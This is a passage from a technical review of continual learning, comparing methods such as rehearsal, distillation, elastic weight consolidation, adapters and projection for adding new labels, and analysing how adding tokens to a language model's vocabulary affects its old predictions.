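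These studies score the old task without competition from new labels, so they can't show that adding very different labels is safe. Animals and vehicles look very different, yet Li, Vodrahalli and colleagues' network got every animal wrong once it had to choose among all ten labels. Closely related labels such as dog and wolf pose several problems at once, because their inputs overlap, they need different answers, and they compete for the same items.

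### Larger and pretrained models

Findings conflict on how model size affects forgetting. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) cites one study in which language models forgot more as size increased from 1 to 7 billion parameters, and another in which larger pretrained models were more resistant. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that models of every size lost earlier abilities as they improved on science questions, and that size made no difference to this trade-off. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and larger ones kept more.

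Part of the disagreement comes from comparing models that differ in more than size. A larger model usually starts with more ability, so it has more to lose. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by training models of several sizes to the same loss on English. They then fine-tuned the models on Spanish to a common target. The larger models forgot less. Among models of the same size, those with longer pretraining forgot more.

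They attribute both results to spare capacity. Language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one of the models they tested, with 6 million parameters, can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. After training on 100 billion tokens, it was close to full and could learn Spanish only by overwriting English. A model with spare capacity doesn't face this limit, but it can still forget for the other reasons.

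The measured benefit of a wider network also depends on the readout. In the table from Davari and colleagues, making the network four times wider raised the old group's accuracy by only 0.4 points with the original readout, but by 5.7 points with a refitted one. A researcher who looked only at the original readout would conclude that width doesn't help, which earlier work had concluded for networks without pretraining. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) adds that the effect of size depends on how much a network changes its features during training.

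Pretraining helps more consistently. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) reviews several studies in which pretrained models forgot less than models that started from random weights. One proposed reason is that pretrained weights lie in flatter regions of the loss, where a given change raises the loss less. Another is that the vectors of different inputs are closer to perpendicular in larger pretrained models. That would make $z \cdot z'$ smaller, which would reduce the effect of each new example on old ones.

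Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no deep forgetting in pretrained image encoders, even when the later training included very few old examples. Part of the reason may be that the encoders had already seen similar pictures. The models' own readouts still lost accuracy on the old labels, so a team that starts from a pretrained encoder should refit the readout before concluding that the encoder has forgotten anything.

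## Ways to train the space further while protecting old labels

Refitting the readout repairs much of the damage from sequential training, but it doesn't recover what the encoder has lost. Protective methods try to prevent that loss during training. Each keeps something from before the extension, such as photographs, a copy of the model or a record of which weights mattered, and uses it to limit harmful changes.

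| Method | What it keeps | What it adds to training | What this promises for old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Some old examples | Their loss | A low average loss on the examples kept |
| Distillation | The previous model | A penalty for departing from its scores | Similar scores, on average, on the training inputs |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The old weights and their importance | A penalty for moving important weights | Little change in average loss, if the weights move only a short way |
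| Projection | Old examples, or statistics of their vectors | A limit on the directions in which weights may move | Almost no change for what it keeps, if the steps are small |
| Separate modules | Every old module, frozen | New modules | Exactly the old scores, if the model uses the right module |
| Backward-compatible training | The old readout | The old readout's loss on the new vectors | New vectors that work with the old readout, on average |

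Only separate modules offer an exact guarantee, and its condition is hard to meet.

### Rehearsal

Rehearsal mixes stored or generated examples of old labels into later training. In 2017, Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *iCaRL*, described a procedure that researchers still use as a baseline. It stores at most $K$ photographs in total, which was 2,000 in their tests on CIFAR-100. When new labels arrive, it takes these steps:

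1. Run the current model on the new and the stored photographs, and record its scores for the old labels.
2. Add outputs for the new labels, then train the encoder and readout on all these photographs together.
3. Cut each old label's store to $K/t$ photographs, where $t$ is the number of labels so far, by deleting from the end of its list.
4. Choose $K/t$ photographs for each new label, one at a time. Each choice is the photograph that brings the mean vector of those chosen closest to the mean of all the label's photographs.
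5. Encode the stored photographs with the new encoder, take each label's mean as its prototype, and classify by the nearest prototype.

The fourth step puts the most representative photographs first, so the third step can later delete the last ones without using the rest of the data. The fifth step updates the prototypes as the encoder changes.

The loss treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Let $g_k$ be the model's current probability of "yes" for label $k$, and $q_k$ the probability recorded in the first step. For a photograph with label $y$, the loss is

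$$-\sum_{k\ \text{new}} \big[\mathbf{1}[k=y]\ln g_k + \mathbf{1}[k\neq y]\ln(1-g_k)\big] \;-\; \sum_{k\ \text{old}} \big[q_k \ln g_k + (1-q_k)\ln(1-g_k)\big].$$

The first sum trains the model on the new labels, and the second is distillation. Even for a stored photograph of a dog, the target for "dog" is the old model's score rather than the true answer, so the procedure tends to preserve the old model's mistakes along with its knowledge.

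Old labels still get a small share of the training. If CIFAR-100's labels arrive ten at a time, with 500 photographs each, the last step has 5,000 photographs for the ten new labels and 2,000 for the 90 old ones. Each new label then has over 20 times as many photographs as each old one. Classifying by prototypes avoids the bias this imbalance creates in the readout. The small store is good enough for computing the prototypes. Using the means of all the training data instead raised accuracy, averaged over the steps, only from 64.1% to 64.5%.

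A low loss on the stored photographs doesn't guarantee good answers on others, but rehearsal gets closer to joint training as the store grows. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reran 19 methods and compared them by how many megabytes each needs beyond the network. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91% with 100 MB. At one byte per colour value, 100 MB holds about 32,500 of the collection's 50,000 training photographs, so with that much memory iCaRL is close to joint training on two thirds of the data.

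Where privacy rules forbid keeping photographs, a model can rehearse old labels on artificial vectors. In *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) freeze a pretrained encoder and train only a small network and the readout on top of it. They divide each label's vectors into clusters, store each cluster's mean and variance, and later use these to generate artificial vectors. They measured accuracy after training on CIFAR-100 in ten successive groups of labels.

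| Training | First nine groups | Last group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only | 0.0% | 90.6% | 9.1% |
| With artificial old vectors | 32.5% | 77.3% | 36.9% |

The method loses 13 points on the newest labels but recovers 32 on the rest. That is a good trade, but the old labels remain far behind. The method also depends on keeping the encoder frozen. In preliminary experiments, Nie and colleagues found that rehearsing stored vectors became ineffective when the encoder drifted.

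### Distillation from the earlier model

Distillation trains the new model to reproduce the old one's scores. It can do without old data altogether. Learning without Forgetting, which Li and Hoiem published in 2016, compares the two models on the new labels' inputs. A common form of the loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k\ \text{old}} p_k^{\text{old}} \ln \tilde{p}_k ,$$

where $p_k^{\text{old}}$ is the old model's probability for label $k$, $\tilde{p}_k$ is the new model's probability when only the old labels compete, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

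The wolf photograph that scored 2 for dog and 1 for cat has probabilities of 73% and 27% between those two labels. Distillation penalises the new model for changing this split, but lowering both scores by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore protects comparisons between old labels but does nothing to prevent new-label bias, where "wolf" outscores both. The loss is also computed only on photographs of wolves, which helps preserve the scores of dogs, because they look similar, but probably does little for trucks.

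In the LibContinual runs, Li and colleagues trained the same small network on the same ten groups of CIFAR-100 labels, using either distillation alone or iCaRL, which also used 2,000 stored photographs. Accuracy averaged over the steps was 44.9% with distillation alone and 63.7% with iCaRL.

Distillation has more relevant examples to use when the new data also contains objects with old labels. This is common in object detection, where a street scene annotated for buses will also contain cars. If "car" is an old label and nobody has marked the cars, ordinary training treats them as background and teaches the model to ignore them. In *CL3DOD* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the old detector first runs on the new data. Training then uses its confident detections as labels, except where they overlap with a new annotation. Khan and colleagues found that restoring these missing labels was the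 most consistent way to retain the old classes, while the benefit of also matching the old detector's scores varied between datasets.

Even perfect distillation might not match joint training. Hess and colleagues conclude that distillation only retains what an encoder has already learned, while rehearsal also restores some of the benefit of training on old and new data together.

### Penalties on important weights

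Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017. It stores the weights $\theta^*$ that the model had before the extension, along with an estimate of how much each one matters to the old labels. The loss for later training is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!2}\right],$$

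with the average in $F_i$ taken over old inputs, before their data is discarded. If a small change in a weight would greatly alter the model's probabilities, $F_i$ is large and the penalty holds that weight like a stiff spring.

Suppose a model has two weights, both at 0, with importances of 10 and 0.1. The new labels' loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(\theta_2-1)^2$, which is lowest when both weights are 1. The table shows the result for different penalty strengths, assuming that the old labels' loss rises by exactly $\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\theta_i^2$.

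| Strength $\lambda$ | First weight | Second weight | Rise in old labels' loss | New labels' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 0.91 |

With a moderate penalty, the model learns mostly by changing the weight that the old labels hardly use. If the penalty is very strong, the weights barely change, which protects the old labels but leaves the new labels' loss close to its starting value of 1.0.

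The assumption about the old loss holds only near the old weights. The formula also treats every weight separately, although the effect of changing one often depends on the others. So the method limits the expected damage, but the loss on a particular label could still be large.

The weight-protection penalty does very poorly when old and new labels compete. Li and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 11.0% when CIFAR-100's labels were added in ten groups and 20.6% when they were added in five. A model that recognised only the last group could reach 10% and 20%, so the penalty had preserved almost nothing usable. One likely reason is that the new labels' output weights have no earlier values for the penalty to hold them to, so they can grow until the new labels outscore the old ones. Weight protection did help in the bird and flower experiments of Yu and colleagues, where the model classified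 by the nearest prototype and had no such output weights.

### Separate modules and adapters

A model can also learn each group of labels in a new module and leave the shared weights unchanged. DER, a method from 2021, trains a whole new network for each group, freezes the earlier ones and joins the vectors from all of them. *DRL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model then grows by a full network at every step. A related method, FOSTER, compresses the resulting model by distillation, which requires extra training.

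With a large pretrained encoder, it is much cheaper to freeze the encoder and add adapters, which are small trainable layers inside it. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Adapter Fusion*, use a common design that runs beside one of the encoder's own blocks:

$$x_{\text{out}} = \text{MLP}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x\,W_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}} .$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the vector from $d$ numbers to $r$, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands it back to $d$. In a standard vision transformer with $d = 768$, an adapter with $r = 16$ has about 25,000 weights, compared with 4.7 million in the block beside it.

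If the old adapters stay frozen and the model is told which group an input belongs to, it computes exactly the same scores as before. In most uses, though, the model has to infer the group. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Anchored Representation Shaping for Pre-Trained Model-Based Continual Learning*, compared existing adapter methods with and without the group supplied. When it was supplied, accuracy stayed nearly flat as groups accumulated. When the models had to infer it, their accuracy at doing so dropped sharply, until it was about the same as their overall accuracy. The models kept the old knowledge but increasingly chose the wrong group.

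EASE runs every adapter on each input, so it doesn't have to choose among them, but it needs more computation with each new group of labels. Zhan and colleagues connect each new adapter to the frozen one before it through a learned gate that sets how much of the earlier adapter's output to keep, so each input needs only one pass through the model.

Liu and colleagues merge the adapters into one. After each group, they combine the newly trained adapter $\theta_t$, the previous merged adapter $\theta^*_{t-1}$ and the new adapter's starting weights $\theta_p$:

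$$\theta^*_t = \beta\,\theta_p + \beta\,\theta^*_{t-1} + (1-2\beta)\,\theta_t .$$

Each weight has its own $\beta$, which is roughly $1/(1+h)$, where $h$ is the curvature of the new labels' loss for that weight. Half of the result comes from the new adapter when $h$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.25, and none of it does when $h$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. This removes the need to choose or store old adapters, but the exact guarantee no longer holds. The paper's theorem bounds the expected loss on data from the current group, and its forgetting term only measures how far the merged adapter has moved, so it puts no limit on the loss for old labels.

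### Limiting the direction of change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another kind of small module. It adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix, and the sum replaces the original. Since this changes the encoder for all inputs, several methods restrict the change to directions that should leave old labels alone. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \cdot \Delta ,$$

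so the old loss hardly changes if $\Delta$ is perpendicular to its gradient. If an old example's gradient is (3, 4) and training on new labels calls for the change (1, 0), projection turns this into (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to (3, 4).

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning*, first train the model freely on the new labels, keeping the old version. They then move the old version towards the new one in directions that preserve the loss on stored old examples, and the new version towards the old one in directions that preserve the loss on new examples. They alternate these moves until the two versions nearly meet. The directions preserve the loss only approximately because the method ignores curvature, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the errors accumulate over many steps, so the old loss isn't perfectly preserved.

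Their comparison is one of the fairest available because every method starts from the same vision transformer and receives the same ten groups of labels. CODA-Prompt trains extra input vectors for a frozen encoder. InfLoRA confines each new module to directions that old inputs hardly use. JANUS, an earlier projection method, adjusts only one version of the model.

| Method | Final accuracy, ImageNet-R | Final accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
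|---|---|---|
| Sequential LoRA, no protection | 58.8% | 79.4% |
| CODA-Prompt | 72.6% | 85.6% |
| JANUS | 72.8% | 84.4% |
| InfLoRA | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Tan and colleagues' method (DUET) | 75.5% | 87.2% |
| Joint training of one LoRA module | 75.2% | 88.0% |

DUET and JANUS keep 128 photographs per group on CIFAR-100 and 256 on ImageNet-R, while CODA-Prompt keeps none. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the old labels separately.

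DUET matches joint training on ImageNet-R, but only joint training of a LoRA module. With two encoders trained without labels, it ended 1.9 and 3.2 points below joint training on the same dataset. In the experiments of Li, Zou and colleagues, joint fine-tuning of the whole encoder reached 83.7%, and an encoder frozen after adapting to the first group reached 77.1%. Differences of a point or two between separate studies mean little, and these figures give little support to the claim that continuing to train the encoder beats stopping early. *CIFNet (2025)* similarly reports that methods with frozen encoders remain competitive with those that keep adapting them.

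### Keeping new vectors comparable with stored ones

Further training can make the vectors in a search index unusable even if the model's answers stay the same. Backward-compatible training, which Shen, Xiong and colleagues proposed in 2020, tries to make the new encoder's vectors usable alongside the old ones. It keeps the old readout $W_{\text{old}}$ frozen and adds its loss on the new vectors, the influence loss:

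$$L = L(W_{\text{new}}, f_{\text{new}}) + \lambda\, L(W_{\text{old}}, f_{\text{new}}) .$$

In the small example from the start, suppose the new encoder rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, so that a typical dog moves from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). The old readout's prototypes haven't moved, so the dog is now at a squared distance of 26 from cat and 50 from dog, and the readout labels it a cat. The influence loss for this dog rises from about 0.02 to about 24, so training pushes the encoder back towards the old orientation.

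The old readout has no weights for new labels. One remedy is to run each new label's examples through the old encoder and use their mean vector as the label's prototype.

Shen and colleagues call two encoders compatible if searching the old stored vectors with new queries is more accurate than searching them with old queries. Accuracy is averaged over searches, so individual searches may still get worse. Shen and colleagues also describe a stricter condition, in which every pair of inputs with the same label must be no further apart than before, and every pair with different labels must be no closer. Training can encourage this but can't guarantee it for inputs outside the training data.

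The two parts of the loss can also conflict. If the old encoder placed wolves among the dogs, the influence loss keeps new vectors near that arrangement, while the new readout has to separate the two. However the two losses are balanced, the stored vectors keep the old encoder's confusions until someone recomputes them. The method was designed mainly for new models trained on larger datasets, and it doesn't replace old data, because without old examples the influence loss can't measure whether dogs still land near the dog prototype.

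### Keeping old labels by barely learning the new ones

The easiest way for a model to avoid forgetting is to learn nothing new, and Khan and colleagues' detection experiments show how well this can score. On nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, the detector first learned cars, trailers and construction vehicles, then buses, trucks and pedestrians. On KITTI, it learned cars, pedestrians and cyclists before vans and trucks. The figures are mean average precision, a detection score out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The KITTI figures cover only its easiest objects.

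| Training | nuScenes, old labels | nuScenes, new labels | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new labels | 46.3 | – | 79.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning on new labels | 8.2 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 26.7 |
| Freeze-and-add | 46.1 | 22.0 | 80.3 | 12.0 |
| Old detector's labels and distillation (CL3DOD) | 45.9 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 28.1 |
| Joint training | 50.1 | 69.8 | 76.5 | 27.1 |

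Freeze-and-add preserves performance on the old labels almost perfectly, but on the new labels it reached less than a third of joint training's score on nuScenes and less than half on KITTI. This weakness can be hard to see in the overall average. On KITTI, freeze-and-add has a higher average than CL3DOD, 53.0 to 51.0, because three of the five labels are old.

On nuScenes, CL3DOD did almost as well as joint training at both keeping the old labels and learning the new ones. It learned the new labels better than fine-tuning did, so learning new labels doesn't always require giving up old ones. The setting suits the method because the same scenes could appear again with only the new objects marked, and the old detector could find the old objects in them. On KITTI, the old labels still lost 13 points. Joint training also raised the score on the old nuScenes labels from 46.3 to 50.1, an improvement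 that a method would miss if it only preserved them.

The gap with joint training widens as more groups of labels are added. On nuScenes, CL3DOD was 2.6 points below joint training overall after the second group and 6.9 points below after a third group of four labels.

Blending the weights of an old model and a new one is an unreliable way to balance old and new labels. *Closing the Oracle Gap* (2025) moved the weights in a straight line from a model trained on the first labels to models trained on later ones. Over the first half of that line, accuracy on the new labels rose while accuracy on the first labels dropped significantly, and this conflict eased only further along.

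### Many small steps and uneven groups

Most tests add labels in equal groups, and the size of those groups greatly affects accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues varied the group size on CIFAR-100. The table shows accuracy averaged over all the steps. The middle column is for a version that trains like iCaRL but classifies with the network's own readout instead of the prototypes.

| New labels per step | iCaRL | iCaRL with the network's readout | Distillation alone |
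|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0% | 36.6% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 64.1% | 59.3% | 44.4% |
| 50 | 68.6% | 68.2% | 64.5% |

The three methods perform similarly when labels are added in two large steps, but their results differ widely over fifty small ones. The figures probably understate the harm from small steps, because the average includes the easy early stages, when there are only a few labels to choose among. At two labels per step, iCaRL scored 57.6% without its distillation loss, slightly better than with it. This may be because each step copies a model that was itself a copy, repeatedly passing on errors.

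Final accuracy also rose with the number of labels added at a time. On CIFAR-100, Nie and colleagues' method ended at 31.6% with five labels at a time, 37.1% with ten and 43.1% with twenty. A team that can wait would do better to add its labels in larger groups.

A shop may add one product this week and fifteen the next. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared adding labels in equal groups with adding them in irregular ones, keeping the number of steps and the method of ordering the labels the same. On CIFAR-100, the irregular groups had between one and fifteen labels. The other tests used photographs of cars and pretrained encoders. MOS trains an adapter for each group, while TUNA, MoAL and CL-LoRA also rely on parts that all groups share.

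| Method | Test | Equal groups | Uneven groups | Uneven groups, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | CIFAR-100 | 49.8% | 43.0% | 49.2% |
| DER | CIFAR-100 | 60.6% | 58.2% | 60.2% |
| MOS | Cars | 70.7% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| TUNA | Cars | 76.7% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| MoAL | Cars | 62.4% | 25.4% | 53.6% |
| CL-LoRA | Cars | 61.3% | 21.2% | 35.6% |

TUNA beats MOS by six points with equal groups but only barely with uneven ones, so methods may rank differently in use than on a standard test. Xu and colleagues suggest that the shared parts work only if vectors from different groups remain comparable, which is harder with irregular groups. The last two methods lost only six or seven points on another collection, ImageNet-A, so they don't always collapse. Their results on cars also varied by 8 to 10 points between runs.

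Part of the problem is that old labels make up a smaller share of the training data when more new labels are added at once. With iCaRL's 2,000 stored photographs and 500 for each new label, the old labels' share is 80% when one label is added and 21% when fifteen are. The first correction therefore averages the loss within each label before averaging over the labels in a training batch, so that a label's influence no longer depends on how many photographs it has.

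The second concerns weight alignment, a common remedy for new-label bias that rescales the new labels' output weights until their average length matches the old labels'. With one new label, that average rests on a single vector. Xu and colleagues multiply the new weights by

$$\gamma = (1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{new}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average length and $\eta$ rises towards 1 as more labels arrive together. If a lone new label has a vector twice the usual length, full alignment would halve it, but with $\eta = 0.2$ the method shortens it by only a tenth. This correction is for models with an ordinary linear readout. For methods built on pretrained encoders, Xu and colleagues instead train a small layer that adjusts the vectors, using current examples and artificial ones for the old labels.

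Accuracy also depends on which labels are added together. Li and colleagues combined five collections, including everyday objects, handwritten digits and clothing, and added the labels either one collection at a time or in random groups drawn from all five. InfLoRA's final accuracy was 83.7% with single collections but 57.1% with random groups, while iCaRL's was about 81% with both. MoE-Adapter4CL, which sends inputs to different expert modules, did better with random groups, rising from 52.9% to 76.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that some methods exploit what the labels in a group have in common, which helps when a group is all digits but not when it mixes digits with shoes.

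## Adding words to a language model's vocabulary

In a language model, the labels are tokens, and every token is also an input. The model predicts the next token from the text so far, and that prediction then becomes part of the text. Each token therefore has an input vector, which represents it in the text, and an output vector, which is used to score it as a possible next token. A stack of layers called the encoder turns the input vectors of the text so far into a hidden vector $h$, and a token with output vector $e_k$ scores $h \cdot e_k$. Some models save memory by using the same vector for both purposes, which is called tied weights.

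A model can handle a new word without a new token by splitting it into pieces already in its vocabulary. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, splits "Frodo" into "F", "ro" and "do". But splitting words makes a text longer, so it takes more computation to process, and the pieces may reveal little about the whole word. *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied this with tweets and BERT, an earlier language model. Word pieces from 2013 could spell almost everything in the tweets of 2014. Yet a model trained on tweets from 2017 scored 6.6% lower at predicting a tweet's country hashtag when it used the 2013 vocabulary instead of a current one. The paper proposed replacing outdated tokens with new ones, which keeps the number of competing labels constant but deletes some of the old ones.

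### What a new token does before any training

Adding an output vector changes the model's predictions immediately, and Hewitt (2021), in *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, worked out by how much. Let $Z = \sum_j \exp(h \cdot e_j)$ be the denominator of the softmax over the $n$ old tokens. A new token adds one term to it, so the probability of old token $k$ becomes

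$$p'(k) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot e_k)}{Z + \exp(h \cdot e_{\text{new}})} = p(k) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \exp(h \cdot e_{\text{new}})/Z} .$$

The last factor is below 1 and is the same for every old token, as expected for competition loss. Hewitt measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\ln(p/p')$ over the old tokens. Since that ratio is the same for all of them, the divergence is $\ln(1 + \exp(h \cdot e_{\text{new}})/Z)$.

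Starting a new token's vector at zero can ruin the model's predictions. The token scores 0 in every context, which adds $\exp(0) = 1$ to the denominator, and $Z$ may be far smaller than 1. The softmax gives the same probabilities if every score shifts by the same amount, so training doesn't determine the general level of the scores. In some models they are all large and negative. If the two most likely old tokens score −50 and −51 and the rest are negligible, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding a token that scores 0 leaves those two with less than one part in a billion trillion of the probability, and the new token takes practically all the rest.

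The smallest version of GPT-2 has this problem. Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to its vocabulary with small random vectors, then the default in a popular software library, which behave much like zero vectors. When asked to continue a sentence about why dogs are great, the model wrote only "Aragorn" and "Frodo". With zero vectors, the divergence exceeded 60 in many contexts, so the old tokens' probabilities had shrunk by a factor of more than $10^{26}$. In GPT-2 large, the divergence was close to zero everywhere.

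Hewitt's remedy is to start the new token at the average of the old output vectors, $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j$. Its contribution to the denominator is then

$$\exp(h \cdot \mu) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j h \cdot e_j\Big) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \exp(h \cdot e_j) = \frac{Z}{n} .$$

The middle step follows from Jensen's inequality, because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The divergence is therefore at most $\ln(1 + 1/n)$. The proof uses no properties of $h$, so the bound holds for any model and any text made of old tokens.

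The same argument applies to $m$ new tokens that all start at the average. Together they add at most $mZ/n$ to the denominator, so the divergence is at most $\ln(1 + m/n)$ and every old token keeps at least $n/(n+m)$ of its probability. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so adding 5,000 more leaves each old token with at least 50,257/55,257 of its probability, a loss of at most about 9%.

The actual loss is usually much smaller, because the bound is reached only when all old tokens have the same score. If the old scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, for example, the loss is about 0.1%. An average can't exceed the highest score, so the most likely old token stays the most likely, and a model that always picks its most likely token will write exactly what it wrote before. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a 0.1% chance at each step means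 that about one in ten 100-token passages will contain a new token. After that token appears, the model's input includes an untrained vector, and the bound no longer applies.

Hewitt also tested how this affects later learning by adding 100 common words to four models and training them on Wikipedia text. Three models learned faster when the new vectors started near the average. With the default vectors, the first training steps mostly lower the new words' probability. GPT-2 large, which didn't have the problem, learned equally fast either way. A low starting probability doesn't slow a token's learning, because the slope of the loss with respect to its output vector is proportional to $1 - p$, which is largest when $p$ is near zero.

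### Training only the new vectors

Once training begins, the starting bound no longer protects the old tokens. One precaution is to train only the new tokens' vectors and freeze everything else. Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this embedding tuning in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*. They taught Llama 3.2, a model with about 3 billion weights, to treat a spare, meaningless symbol in its vocabulary as multiplication. The training set had 1,000 examples, such as 20 and 26 with the symbol between them and the answer 520. The table compares training every weight with training only the symbol's vector of 3,072 numbers.

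| Training | New symbol: correct | Ordinary multiplication: correct | Addition: correct | Addition: answered with the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 63.5% | 100% | 0% |
| All weights | 77.2% | 77.0% | 0% | 76.2% |
| The symbol's vector | 81.4% | 63.7% | 100% | 0% |

After full training, the model multiplied the numbers even when the question contained a plus sign. The training data had no addition questions, so multiplying everything didn't increase the training error. The model may still have been able to add, as in the earlier cases where a little retraining restored old answers, but Pethkar and colleagues didn't test this. With embedding tuning, an addition question goes through the same calculation as before because it doesn't contain the new symbol. The change of 0.2 points on ordinary multiplication amounts to two questions in a thousand and may come from random sampling.

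The new symbol ended up more accurate than the ordinary multiplication sign. The original model got 58% to 65% right with each of four ways of writing multiplication, and 73% when the researchers combined its answers. They suggest that the trained vector likewise draws on several old tokens. In their theory, a new token's vector is a weighted sum of at most $s$ old ones,

$$e_{\text{new}} = \sum_i \alpha_i e_i \quad \text{with at most } s \text{ of the } \alpha_i \text{ different from zero.}$$

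They prove that the number of examples needed for each new token grows in proportion to $s$ and only logarithmically with vocabulary size. But the proof applies to a procedure that searches for the best such sum, and in the experiments the vector could take any value.

In their second experiment, they replaced real words in ordinary sentences with 100 made-up words, producing lines such as "The fiber in glor helps regulate blood zorp levels", and trained seven models on 1,000 of these sentences. To measure forgetting, they compared each model's loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, before and after this training. Training all weights raised the loss by 0.5 to 11.6, and LoRA, the low-rank method from the previous section, raised it by 1.1 to 8.8. Embedding tuning raised it by 0.00 in all seven models, and six of them learned the made-up words best with this method.

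They then added Spanish, German or Arabic to Qwen2.5-3B, using 1,000 Wikipedia texts for each language. The original loss on English was 2.01. In the table, a lower loss on the new language means the model learned it better.

| Training | Spanish: loss | Spanish: change in English loss | German: loss | German: change in English loss | Arabic: loss | Arabic: change in English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
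| All weights | 5.56 | +9.83 | 6.80 | +9.81 | 7.95 | +11.95 |
| LoRA | 3.17 | +0.66 | 3.29 | +0.49 | 3.95 | +0.46 |
| New vectors | 2.30 | −0.04 | 3.27 | −0.08 | 2.82 | 0.00 |

The results for full training are so bad that they make a poor baseline. After full training on Arabic, Qwen2.5's English loss was about 14, worse than the loss of about 11.9 it would get by guessing at random among its roughly 152,000 tokens. It also learned Arabic much less well than the other models did. Full training with suitable settings should do better in both languages, and Harmon and colleagues usually found much milder forgetting. None of the alternatives used rehearsal, which would mix ordinary text into the training data. The experiments therefore show that embedding tuning is much safer than unprotected training, but not that it beats rehearsal.

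### How far the "zero forgetting" guarantee goes

Pethkar and colleagues say that embedding tuning causes zero forgetting by construction. Their proof assumes that no token, old or new, is ever followed by a new one. The result is then immediate, since text made of old tokens never involves a new vector. But a model that meets this assumption can read the new words but never write them.

The experiments drop both assumptions. Each made-up word has a trainable output vector as well as an input vector, so it takes some probability from the old words whenever the model predicts the next token. The relative probabilities of old tokens are still guaranteed to stay the same on old text. If the new tokens together take a share $q$ of the probability at some position, the loss on the next old token rises by $-\ln(1-q)$. A reported increase of 0.00 means less than 0.005, so the made-up words typically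 took less than about 0.5% of the probability on WikiText.

That is a small loss, but WikiText is an easy test. The made-up words had replaced words such as "broccoli" and "sugar" in the training sentences, so they had become synonyms for them. A model would confuse the two only where one of them fits, and "broccoli" seldom fits in a Wikipedia article. Testing the trained models on the original versions of the training sentences would have shown whether they now predict "glor" instead of the real word.

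The negative values in the language table also need explaining. If English text is split into the same tokens as before and the old vectors haven't moved, then by Hewitt's formula new output vectors can only raise the loss on that text. Pethkar and colleagues suggest that Spanish and German might improve a model's English because the languages are related. But their largest improvement, 0.15, came from adding Arabic to a bigger version of Qwen2.5. Perhaps the model used to measure the original loss already included the new tokens, untrained, and training reduced the loss by making them less probable in English text. Alternatively, the new tokens may have changed how the English text was split.

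### Protein structures as tokens

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models*, tested a model after adding new tokens and again after the training that followed, which separates the effects of the two steps. They taught a 9-billion-parameter language model to write a protein's three-dimensional shape as a string of tokens, one for each amino acid. They compared eight existing codes, each adding 512 to 8,192 tokens. To see whether the model kept its general abilities, they gave it 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

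| Model | Accuracy | Average length of written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 661 tokens |
| New tokens added, no training | 77.4% | – |
| After training, seven of the codes | 72.6% to 76.3% | 331 to 379 tokens |

Adding the tokens didn't change the result on any of the 350 questions. The original model wrote about 230,000 tokens of reasoning to answer them, so the new, untrained tokens could have appeared at many points. Competition from the new tokens was therefore negligible at this stage, and the later changes must come from training.

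Accuracy fell for all seven codes, by 3.1 points on average, even though the training data included general text. These seven comparisons are weaker evidence than seven separate experiments because they all use the same questions and the same original result. With 350 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is about 2.3 points. No two of the trained models differed significantly. A small loss is likely, but its size is uncertain.

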